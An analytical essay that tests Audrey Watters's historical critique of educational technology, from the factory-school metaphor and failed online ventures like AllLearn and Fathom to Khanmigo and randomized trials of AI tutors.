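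So the Google Books evidence fits the claim that after 1970 the phrase became a standard way to call schools out of date, but it can't show that Toffler's generation invented the comparison. Toffler thought the time of factories was over, unlike Cubberley, who saw them as modern. Active History, a Canadian history site, describes a group of "radical revisionist" historians, including Michael Katz and Joel Spring, who also attacked American public schooling in the late 1960s and early 1970s.

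### Horn's objection

Michael Horn made the best challenge to Watters on this point in *The Quest for an "Automatic Teacher"*, his review of her book *Teaching Machines* in the Winter 2022 issue of *Education Next*. He thinks she misunderstands why people talk about a factory model. He accepts that much of what they criticize came from Prussia. But standardized testing and the "scientific management" of Frederick Winslow Taylor, who timed workers' movements to make them more efficient, also entered American schools, and Horn says factories clearly inspired both. He cites *Tinkering Toward Utopia*, a history of school reform by David Tyack and Larry Cuban.

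Horn is himself involved in the dispute. He co-founded the Clayton Christensen Institute for Disruptive Innovation, and Watters's 2015 essay lists him among the people who say the factory model no longer works. But he is right about the 1910s. Education Week (1998) reports that reformers brought Taylor's principles into classrooms, "complete with time-and-motion studies".

Watters grants much of this in Hack Education's *The History of the School Bell*. Her main example is Gary, Indiana, where William Wirt became superintendent in 1908. Wirt's pupils moved between classrooms, workshops and the playground when a bell rang, so no part of the building stood empty. Efficiency reformers loved the plan because it saved money. Dewey praised it too, and insisted that its industrial features were not there "to turn out good workers for the steel company". Haley attacked it in 1924 as "the factory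 system carried into the public school".

The reach of such reforms is less clear. In 1929, versions of the Gary plan operated in 1,068 schools with about 730,000 pupils, or roughly 3 percent of public enrollment. In the 1910s, half of American pupils still attended one-room schools. Automatic bells became common only after the Second World War. But Watters also says that efficiency reforms influenced the ordinary timetable, through 45-minute periods and the Carnegie Unit, which measures a course by hours of instruction.

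That makes Duncan's version easier to defend than Khan's or Brooks's. In 2010 Duncan described a model about a century old and named seat-time rules, which do come from the efficiency era. But he was wrong to suggest that little else had changed, and he repeated the mistake in 2018. *Why Has the "School as Factory" Metaphor Persisted?* (Cuban, 2019) quotes him saying that the world was radically different from a hundred years earlier "but unfortunately education isn't much different".

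Watters had in effect replied to Horn in April 2015, when she told critics that she knew the phrase was a metaphor. She objected to its use because people who compare schools to factories imply that schools are obsolete. In the original essay, she says she thinks these people want an "upgrade" to new software and hardware that moves control from teachers to engineers and from government to the market. This explains well why the phrase appeals to people who sell things to schools, but it doesn't answer Horn, because a metaphor used to sell products can still describe something that happened.

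Most of the historians side with Watters on the larger story, including Cuban, whom Horn cites as an authority. In a post reproduced in Big Education Ape's *Reformers Creating a Usable Past* (2013), Cuban says the technology reformers' story of assembly-line schools that never changed is a myth, told by people with "selective memories". Schneider (2015), in *American schools are modeled after factories and treat students like widgets. Right?*, agrees that pupils are often bored but denies that a factory design is the reason. Dorn, in *Duke English professor falls into historiography hole*, calls such histories a "rhetorical crutch" for arguments about change. The professor is Cathy Davidson, who popularized the 65% figure about future jobs and had written that public education was designed to teach the division of labor.

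In 1983, Carl Kaestle, a historian of early American schools, offered what may be the best way to settle the dispute. He thought schools had become like factories in some respects, but not necessarily by copying them or by preparing children to work in them. Schools and workplaces shared an enthusiasm for efficiency and control. On this view, Horn is right about the resemblance, and Watters is right that the usual story gets its cause and date wrong.

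### AllLearn, Fathom and amnesia

False histories can also displace true ones. In 2016 an article for startup founders and investors credited the University of Phoenix, a for-profit college, with inventing e-learning, but the University of Illinois was already teaching with a computer system called PLATO in the 1960s. Hack Education (2016) corrected the article and noted that the mistake was convenient because it credits private companies with creating online learning.

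Watters calls the wider problem "ed-tech amnesia", meaning that people forget what happened five or ten years ago as well as in the 1950s. She had worked on the theme since at least *The hidden history of ed-tech* (Watters, 2014). Her main examples in the 2020 talk are two online ventures that famous universities started in 2000.

AllLearn belonged to Yale, Stanford, Oxford and Princeton, though Princeton left after a year. It had more than $12 million in investment and sold non-credit courses, mainly to the universities' own graduates. It had offered 110 courses by the time it closed in 2006, according to CHECKpoint eLearning's *Failure of a Prestigious Venture* (2006). If it spent all the money, each course cost roughly $110,000 to provide. More than 11,000 students took part, which works out to about $1,100 invested per student. Students paid $200 to $300 per course.

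Columbia University's venture, Fathom, did worse. Watters puts Columbia's investment at $30 million, while Publishers Weekly's *Columbia Scuttles Web Course Venture* (2003) reported more than $25 million. The student newspaper Yale Daily News reported that Columbia gave Fathom $14.9 million in 2001 and that Fathom earned $700,000 that year. Fathom closed in 2003.

Watters is most bothered by what happened to the leaders. Richard Levin, the president of Yale, had chaired AllLearn. In 2014 he became chief executive of Coursera, a company offering free online courses from well-known universities. Michael Crow, who she says headed Fathom, became president of Arizona State University. By late 2020 Michael Chasen, co-founder of the course-software company Blackboard, and Daphne Koller, co-founder of Coursera, each had a new startup selling schools alternatives or additions to Zoom. Watters expected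 them to advertise their experience, though she thought they had never shown any willingness to learn from their mistakes.

She is wrong about Crow's position, which she seems to have taken from Wikipedia. He didn't run Fathom. Ann Kirschner was its president and chief executive, and in April 2000 CyberTimes, an online column of *The New York Times*, called her its "primary architect". Crow was Columbia's executive vice provost and spoke for the venture in the launch announcement that LISNews carried.

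Levin hadn't forgotten AllLearn. When *The New York Times* interviewed him about his new job, he brought it up himself and said it had come too early, before home internet connections could carry the video. But Hill (2014), in *Coursera CEO Interview*, found no one at the time who blamed bandwidth, and AllLearn had offered its courses on CD-ROM. Hill pointed to what Levin told the *Yale Daily News* in 2006, that he was disappointed that "we weren't able to find a way to make this successful economically". Oxford also blamed costs, in a statement quoted by *Times Higher Education*. Columbia hadn't forgotten Fathom either, and called it an "ill-fated experiment" in a report on online learning (Columbia University, 2014).

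Amnesia therefore seems the wrong word for the people at the top, because Levin remembered the failure but changed his explanation for it, which is arguably worse than forgetting. Connections were faster by 2014, but Coursera still had to find enough people who would pay.

Yet people did remember some of the lesson. In 2003 Kirschner said that selling degrees and certificates was "the way to go". In 2006 Levin thought courses for credit might have earned AllLearn more. His plan for Coursera in 2014 was to give the courses away and charge for certificates, close to what he and Kirschner had concluded from their losses. Watters had expected Coursera to fail as well, and in late 2020, a few months before it sold shares to the public, she still wasn't sure it had a sustainable business.

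Watters argues that this history is forgotten because Silicon Valley despises history. In her account, newcomers with no background in education treat their ignorance as a strength, and because they believe in "disruption", they count anything new as progress. She quotes Anthony Levandowski, a self-driving car engineer, who told *The New Yorker* that he didn't know why we study history and that "in technology, all that matters is tomorrow."

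This may describe some startups, but it doesn't fit AllLearn or Fathom. Universities ran both, and Simon Schama, a professional historian, welcomed Fathom, saying that learning was "on the verge of a revolution". Watters partly recognizes the difficulty when she says in the same talk that course-management software, plagiarism detectors and online exam monitoring all have roots in universities.

Institutions may also repeat themselves for reasons that better memory wouldn't remove. *Reforming Again, Again, and Again* (Cuban, 2021), first published in 1990, asks why the same school reforms keep returning and rejects the usual answer that reformers are irrational. David Labaree, who republished it, stresses that schools depend on the support of taxpayers, parents and policymakers. If so, a university president who knows about Fathom may still start an online venture when everyone expects one.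 Watters's remedy is to keep records. For example, a Hack Education database of ed-tech closures in 2018 lists the college alternative MissionU, with $11.5 million in investment, and UniversityNow, with $40.5 million.

### Pressey, Skinner and what their failures prove

Watters tells her longest history of failure in *Teaching Machines*. Sidney Pressey, a psychologist at Ohio State University who had profited from standardized tests, built his "Automatic Teacher" in 1924. It showed students multiple-choice questions and recorded their answers. With a lever in one position, it would not move on until the student had chosen correctly. Pressey hoped to automate giving and grading tests, and then some of the teaching.

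Watters tells The MIT Press Reader that the Great Depression ruined Pressey's chances, because people sensibly preferred to pay for teachers. But the Depression started five years after the machine was built, so it can't be the whole explanation. Another reason, according to the book, is that making scientific equipment was very different from publishing tests.

B. F. Skinner's 1950s teaching machine was based on behaviorism, the school of psychology that explains learning as behavior shaped by reinforcement. It presented one small step at a time and told the student immediately whether the answer was right. Watters says in the interview that Skinner started before Sputnik, when manufacturers saw little money in educational technology. She also says he was so strict about his theory that others couldn't follow the science. Several of his students, who were less strict, made more money from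 teaching machines than he did.

Bad timing explains only Skinner's early difficulties. After Sputnik, the government and the public were eager to improve schools, and Skinner tried to persuade James Bryant Conant, the former president of Harvard, that his machine would improve them. He also had a contract with the Rheem Manufacturing Company. The machine still failed, and Horn, summarizing the book, blames flawed business models and production mistakes. Bessette, who reviewed the book favorably, stresses that none of the inventors had taught in a school and that they couldn't understand why districts weren't rushing to buy their machines.

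Horn concludes that if the machines failed as businesses, their history is weak evidence about whether such machines can teach. A device that teaches well may never reach a classroom because its manufacturer delivers it late. Publishers, companies and the military also adopted the method's small steps and instant feedback, so the method lasted longer than the machines.

The same reasoning weakens Horn's next argument. He contrasts Skinner's few customers with the more than 100 million users of Khan Academy and the 50 million children served by the maker of ABCmouse, a learning app. Bessette answers that such successes measure sales and users rather than educational benefit. Horn partly concedes this when he says that whether today's products succeed in personalizing learning is "a different question". The book does show that inventors have promised the same things for a hundred years, and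 that each generation, in Watters's words, assumed that "this time, things would be different".

Horn also goes too far in charging that Watters is "primarily just ranting" against all digital education technology. In the book's conclusion, she rejects "technologies of behavioral control", and in the 2020 talk she distinguishes course-management software, which she finds merely unimaginative, from exam-monitoring software, which she calls spyware. But in the same conclusion she calls for ways of sharing knowledge "that depend on humans rather than machines", which leaves little room for any software. Her view also seems to have hardened. In 2012 she complained that Khan's history left out Seymour Papert, who wanted children to learn by programming computers themselves. By 2021, according to Horn, she was calling Papert a behaviorist.

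## The argument applied to AI in schools

Watters's newsletter has the motto "Ed-Tech Criticism. AI Refusal." In it, she often makes two separate arguments about AI in the same post. The historical argument, which comes from the two talks, is that people want AI in schools because of a story that is much older than its sellers seem to know. The moral argument is that schools should reject AI because of how companies make and use it, whatever its effect on learning.

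### The name and the first AI tutors

In Second Breakfast's *What We Talk About When We Talk About AI in Education*, Watters begins with the term "artificial intelligence", which the computer scientist John McCarthy introduced in his proposal for a workshop held at Dartmouth College in 1956. Watters calls the term a sales pitch, "meant to catch the eye of a philanthropic funder". She may be right, since people do choose their words for funders, but in the 2011 interview she quotes, McCarthy says only that he needed a name when he wrote the proposal, and that "machine intelligence", which someone else used later, was a better choice.

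Watters has better evidence that AI reached schools before ChatGPT's release in 2022. Drawing on an article by Shayan Doroudi, she points out that many early AI researchers wanted to understand human learning as well as machine learning. Papert, for example, also co-directed MIT's AI Lab. In the late 1960s, researchers built the first intelligent tutoring system, a program meant to teach one pupil at a time. In *Stuck Character Service*, a post from spring 2026, Watters uses this history against people who excuse disappointing products by saying "it's early days". AI tutors "are not the future; they're the past", she writes. In Second Breakfast's *Broken Record*, she says promoters have since renamed the idea "adaptive learning", then "personalized learning" and now AI tutors.

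The claim that "it's early days" is therefore false of AI tutors in general but partly true of the current kind. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) explains that the older programs could tell a pupil that an answer was wrong and show a prewritten hint. Unlike a chatbot, they couldn't discuss the mistake. Watters also says that ChatGPT had been around for "almost five years", when it had been around for about three and a half.

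### MOOCs, grants and robot tutors

In 2012 John Hennessy, then president of Stanford University, predicted a technological "tsunami" in education. Many people expected massive open online courses, or MOOCs, to transform universities. At a Stanford summit on AI and education in early 2026, Hennessy asked whether anyone remembered "the MOOC revolution" and could explain why this time would be different. The panelists seemed sure the revolution had now arrived. Watters tells the story in Second Breakfast's *The Broken Record*, using an account by Dan Meyer, who writes about math education. She is annoyed that nobody on stage or in the audience reminded Hennessy of his 2012 prediction.

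This is a poor example of amnesia, since Hennessy brought up the MOOCs himself. Like Richard Levin after AllLearn, he remembered the failure. But at least in this account, he did not mention his own part in the excitement.

Watters concludes that there will be no AI tutor revolution, just as there was none from MOOCs, personalized learning, computer-assisted instruction or teaching machines. She also lists school ventures built on much the same idea and backed by many of the same investors: Rocketship, Summit Learning, AltSchool and now Alpha School. A list of failures is weak evidence about a new product unless the failures had a common cause. Watters quotes Meyer, who proposes that "it's humans who help humans do hard things", while these technologies isolate the pupil with a machine. His explanation is more useful than the list because researchers can test it on a chatbot.

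In July 2025 the US Education Department announced that grants could pay for AI-based teaching materials, AI-enhanced tutoring and preparation for AI jobs. In Second Breakfast's *The Prime Directive*, Watters says the announcement reads like every ed-tech grant program of the past twenty years, with "AI" in place of "personalized learning", "learn to code" and "future ready". She notes that the government was still withholding about $5 billion in basic funding that schools had expected on 1 July.

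This is better evidence for the last step in her argument, that stories influence budgets, than anything about the 65% statistic, because here officials wrote the fashionable term into the grant conditions. It still doesn't show that they would have spent the money differently without the story. Watters asserts the resemblance to older programs but doesn't compare the texts.

Watters describes the mechanism most fully in *What Stories Are We Told?*, a post from August 2026. She draws on an essay by Danny Katch about American chain stores, whose executives locked up toothpaste because of an exaggerated story about shoplifting and probably lost sales as a result. Watters thinks education leaders make the same sort of "vibes-based" decisions when they hear that schools are failing and that AI will save labor. Her example is the Salamanca Central School District, where the story was enough to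 start a plan for robot tutors but not to keep it from quickly falling apart. The superintendent told *The New York Times* that people wouldn't have minded a machine that did the same things but looked like a golden retriever.

### Khanmigo

Sal Khan's chatbot, Khanmigo, is the best test of the historical argument, because Khan made specific promises and later commented on the results. OpenAI approached him in the summer of 2022, before it released ChatGPT, and gave Khan Academy early access to a stronger model, GPT-4. Khan Academy used it to build a tutor that asks guiding questions rather than simply giving the answer. In a 2023 TED Talk, Khan predicted that giving every student on the planet a personal AI tutor would bring "probably the biggest positive transformation that education has ever seen".

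Three years later, he told Chalkbeat that for many students Khanmigo was "a non-event" and that "they just didn't use it much." He compared it to sitting at the back of a classroom and waiting for students to ask for help, which most won't do. Kristen DiCerbo, Khan Academy's chief learning officer, also said she was not yet seeing a revolution in education. Kristen Musall, a geometry teacher at an Indiana high school that adopted Khanmigo early, said it frustrated her students because it sometimes made mistakes and wouldn't give away answers. She no longer uses it in class, though her superintendent still finds it beneficial.

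In *RIP Khanmigo & Edtech Industry Dreams of AI Tutors*, Meyer declared the idea of AI tutors dead. Khan objected in *Khanmigo's First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI*, saying that his remark was about Khanmigo's first version and that his team had used the lesson to build something better.

In Second Breakfast's *And I Would Have Gotten Away With It Too*, Watters replied to the interview. She says that when an ed-tech revolution fails, its promoters blame the teachers, then the students, and then make the product hard to avoid. She takes DiCerbo's remark that students "aren't great at asking questions well" as an example of blaming students. That seems a little unfair, because the remark also describes a fault in the product. A confused student often can't say what is confusing, and a good tutor finds out what it is.

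Her last point fits the facts better. Khan Academy has redesigned its site so that Khanmigo takes part while students work through problems, and a spokesperson said this was because students weren't seeking its help as much as the organization had hoped. Watters compares it to the learning management system, the software schools use to distribute assignments and grades. She says that teachers and students hate the software but had to use it, and that schools now can't function when it breaks down.

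However, the comparison makes her prediction harder to defend. If schools can make an unpopular product unavoidable, then some ed-tech products have had lasting success, at least for their sellers, and Khanmigo could too. Watters partly admits this when she says that robot tutors may come because "technological autocrats will give us no choice".

Within days of the interview, Khan Academy, TED and the testing company ETS announced the Khan TED Institute. It plans to offer a bachelor's degree in AI for as little as $10,000, which students would earn by showing competence. Its partners include Google, Microsoft and the consultancies Bain and McKinsey, but no university. Watters was astonished that people who had just read about Khanmigo took the new promise seriously. She compares the institute to the coding bootcamps of a decade or so ago, which also promised jobs of the future and mostly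 tried to bypass universities. The comparison is a good reason to ask who will recognize the degree, but the institute is too new for anyone to know whether it will fail.

### What earlier failures can predict

An obvious objection to Watters is that the failure of one technology doesn't predict the failure of a different one. Pressey's 1924 machine could check a multiple-choice answer, but we can't infer from it how well a language model can explain fractions. AI has also advanced faster than most forecasters expected. AI systems now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

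Watters calls AI "fancy autocomplete" and doubts that the technology "will ever be all that good". Her history of education technology can't support these claims about AI's capabilities, and recent progress has made them much less plausible.

The history is more relevant to whether schools and pupils adopt a tool and keep using it, which a better model may not change much. Philip Oreopoulos, an economist at the University of Toronto who has studied Khanmigo, told Chalkbeat that the technology is "ready to go" for a keen student who wants a tutor. "The issue is that most students don't use it that way," he said.

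Unlike Skinner's machine and other earlier teaching machines, AI can do pupils' homework for them, and this is a large difference. Musall says that a few of her most advanced students use AI to learn new topics, but more use it to find answers. In a Pew survey from late 2025, most American teenagers said that cheating with AI was at least somewhat common at their school. Pupils have therefore adopted AI on a large scale without waiting for schools to buy it. Watters's examples of failed products are a poor guide to this adoption, but a better guide to software that requires pupils to do the work themselves.

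### Two sigma and the trials

Promoters of AI tutors, including Khan in his TED Talk, often cite a 1984 paper by the psychologist Benjamin Bloom. Bloom reported that tutoring raised results by two standard deviations, or "two sigma", enough to move an average student to about the 98th percentile. Watters calls the finding "utterly un-replicated". In her conference slides *I'm Sorry. There's Been a Misunderstanding* (Watters, 2025), she places Bloom's paper near an old prediction that millions of schoolchildren would soon have such tutoring from computers.

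She is right to distrust the number. Oreopoulos and Low cite reviews of randomized trials in which tutoring had an average effect of about 0.3 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 62nd percentile. That is still among the largest effects of anything schools do, but Khan promised something human tutors don't usually achieve.

Some short trials of AI tutors have nevertheless found large effects. Gregory Kestin and colleagues (2025) gave Harvard physics students one lesson in a well-run active class and another from an AI tutor designed for the course, in random order. Students learned about twice as much with the tutor, according to a test immediately afterward. Live in the Future, a website that summarizes the trial, reports that it included 194 students and that the tutor's advantage was 0.73 to 1.3 standard deviations, in 49 minutes instead of 60. The trial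 covered two lessons at a very selective university, so it shows only what a carefully built tutor can do for people who use it as intended.

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) studied nearly a thousand Turkish high school students. Those who practiced math with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot solved 48% more practice problems correctly than students without AI, but scored 17% lower on a later exam that they took unaided. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm. AEI, a think tank, concludes that the design of the tutor "mattered enormously". AEI also describes a later trial with more than 700 students in ten high schools, all of whom had the same chatbot. For some of them, a second program chose practice problems to suit each student, and this group scored 0.15 standard deviations higher than the others on the unaided final exam. The trial therefore measured the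 effect of choosing problems this way, not the effect of having a chatbot.

Even an ordinary chatbot doesn't always harm learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay with or without AI. Those with AI scored higher on a test taken without it, and a smaller advantage remained a week later. The gain lasted for students who used AI as a tutor and faded for those who had it write for them. But students chose how to use it, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

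The largest and longest test in ordinary public schools is the trial by Oreopoulos and Low. Over two school years, they randomly assigned whole grades in 18 Tennessee middle schools to use Khan Academy with Khanmigo in daily remedial math sessions or to continue with their usual sessions, which mixed teaching with other math software. Assignment to the Khan program raised scores by about 0.06 standard deviations per school year, and by about 0.08 in the second year.

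Khanmigo probably contributed little to these gains, which were close to those that other researchers have estimated for Khan Academy without AI. Pupils also rarely consulted it, according to the second-year records. Although 96 percent messaged it at least once, the typical pupil did so in only 17 percent of the exercise sessions that included a mistake. Only about one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Many of the others were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions, clicks on suggested prompts or replies like "idk".

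In January 2026, during the trial, Khan Academy made the chat window open by default, and Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often pupils wrote in it. This is some evidence against Khan's claim that a better design will solve the problem, but they couldn't test the full redesign, which came after the trial.

In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan prefers to "anchor on" a different figure, 0.14 standard deviations, which is an estimate for pupils who took part for the whole of the second year. The same calculation over both years gives about 0.09, and both figures measure the whole program, not the chatbot. Still, the program cost roughly $15 per pupil per year, while intensive human tutoring often costs several thousand dollars. A school that can't afford tutors might reasonably want a small gain at that price, and Watters doesn't address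 this in her posts on Khanmigo.

LA School Report describes a Stanford study that also found low use. Pupils were supposed to spend an hour a week with an AI tutoring program but averaged about two minutes in one district and five in another. Use can be much higher when teachers organize it. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports an eight-week trial with 1,763 pupils in Sierra Leone, where teachers were asked to build Google's AI into half of their weekly math lessons. About 69 percent of pupils used it, and scores rose by 0.258 standard deviations. The trial was short and Google was testing its own product, but this is the best evidence against the idea that pupils will always ignore an AI tutor. It also fits Meyer's explanation quite well, because a teacher was leading the lesson.

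### Refusal

Watters's moral argument doesn't depend on any of these results. She writes in *War Pigs* (Second Breakfast, June 2025) that it doesn't matter to her whether AI works, because it is "unethical, immoral, politically regressive, environmentally destructive". Even excellent trials showing "massive 'learning gains'" wouldn't change her mind. Her reasons include OpenAI's pursuit of military contracts, the energy that data centers use, sexual images of children in training data, and the badly paid contractors who must look at violent and sexual material to label it.

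In the same post, Watters says there is plenty of evidence that AI is bad for thinking. She can hold both this view and her moral objection, but readers need to consider the evidence for each separately. If good results couldn't weaken her moral case, bad results don't strengthen it. That case depends on how particular companies behave, and some of that behavior could change. For example, a school that ran a freely available model on its own computers would avoid paying OpenAI, but the model might still have been trained on the images she objects to.

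Watters concludes that teachers, students and schools are free to decline a technology altogether. In *The Right to Say "No"*, Watters (2025) describes a symposium on technology ethics at Duquesne University, which she says was the first technology event in her more than fifteen years as an education writer to treat "No" as a viable answer. At other events, speakers admit that a technology does harm and then discuss how to use it "for good", so declining it never comes up. In July 2025 she wished that just one school would tell ed-tech and AI companies, "We are not your test bed." She also thinks that talk of an inevitable AI future teaches students the wrong lesson. She told The MIT Press Reader that teachers want students to have some control over their own learning, and that "to say that the future is already written is antithetical to that".

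Eduwonk (2026), an education policy blog, takes the opposite view. It argues that attempts to contain new technologies have failed outside truly authoritarian countries, so how schools respond to AI matters more than whether they like it. This argument applies well to the chatbot on a pupil's phone, which a school can't do much about after hours, but less well to a contract for tutoring software, which a school can decline to sign. In 2026, for instance, New York City withdrew its plans for a high school focused on AI.

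A harder problem for refusal is that pupils may use commercial products on their own instead. Peggy Buffington, the superintendent of Musall's district, prefers Khanmigo to those products because it won't do pupils' homework. The Turkish trial gives her some support, because the version with hints mostly avoided the harm that the ordinary chatbot did. But her argument works only if pupils who have Khanmigo choose it over a chatbot that gives them the answer, and the Tennessee pupils often didn't consult Khanmigo even when it was one click away.

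Watters's latest target is a more moderate view of AI. Her talk on 23 November 2026, "Refusing 'Normal Technology'", responded to the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) rejects both utopian and dystopian visions of a superintelligent machine. They call AI "normal" in the way that electricity and the internet are. They mean this as a description of AI today, a prediction about its near future and advice on how to treat it. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the announcement of a talk at Harvard, Narayanan separates progress in AI methods from the building of applications and from their adoption, and expects even transformative effects to arrive slowly.

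In an earlier newsletter, Watters had objected to calling AI "normal". She asked what the push to do so means for people whose minds don't fit the norm, given the links she sees between AI, intelligence testing and eugenics. She has also complained that the label, like "this changes everything", gives the industry power to decide what AI means.

Yet Watters's historical argument needs Narayanan's distinction between capability and adoption, which allows her to accept that AI has become very capable and still doubt that AI tutors will transform schools. The main disagreement is over what to do. In *GenAI is Normal Edtech*, Furze treats AI in education as a normal technology and compares it to the internet, phones and electricity. But many schools now make pupils put their phones away during lessons, so a technology can be normal without schools having to use it.
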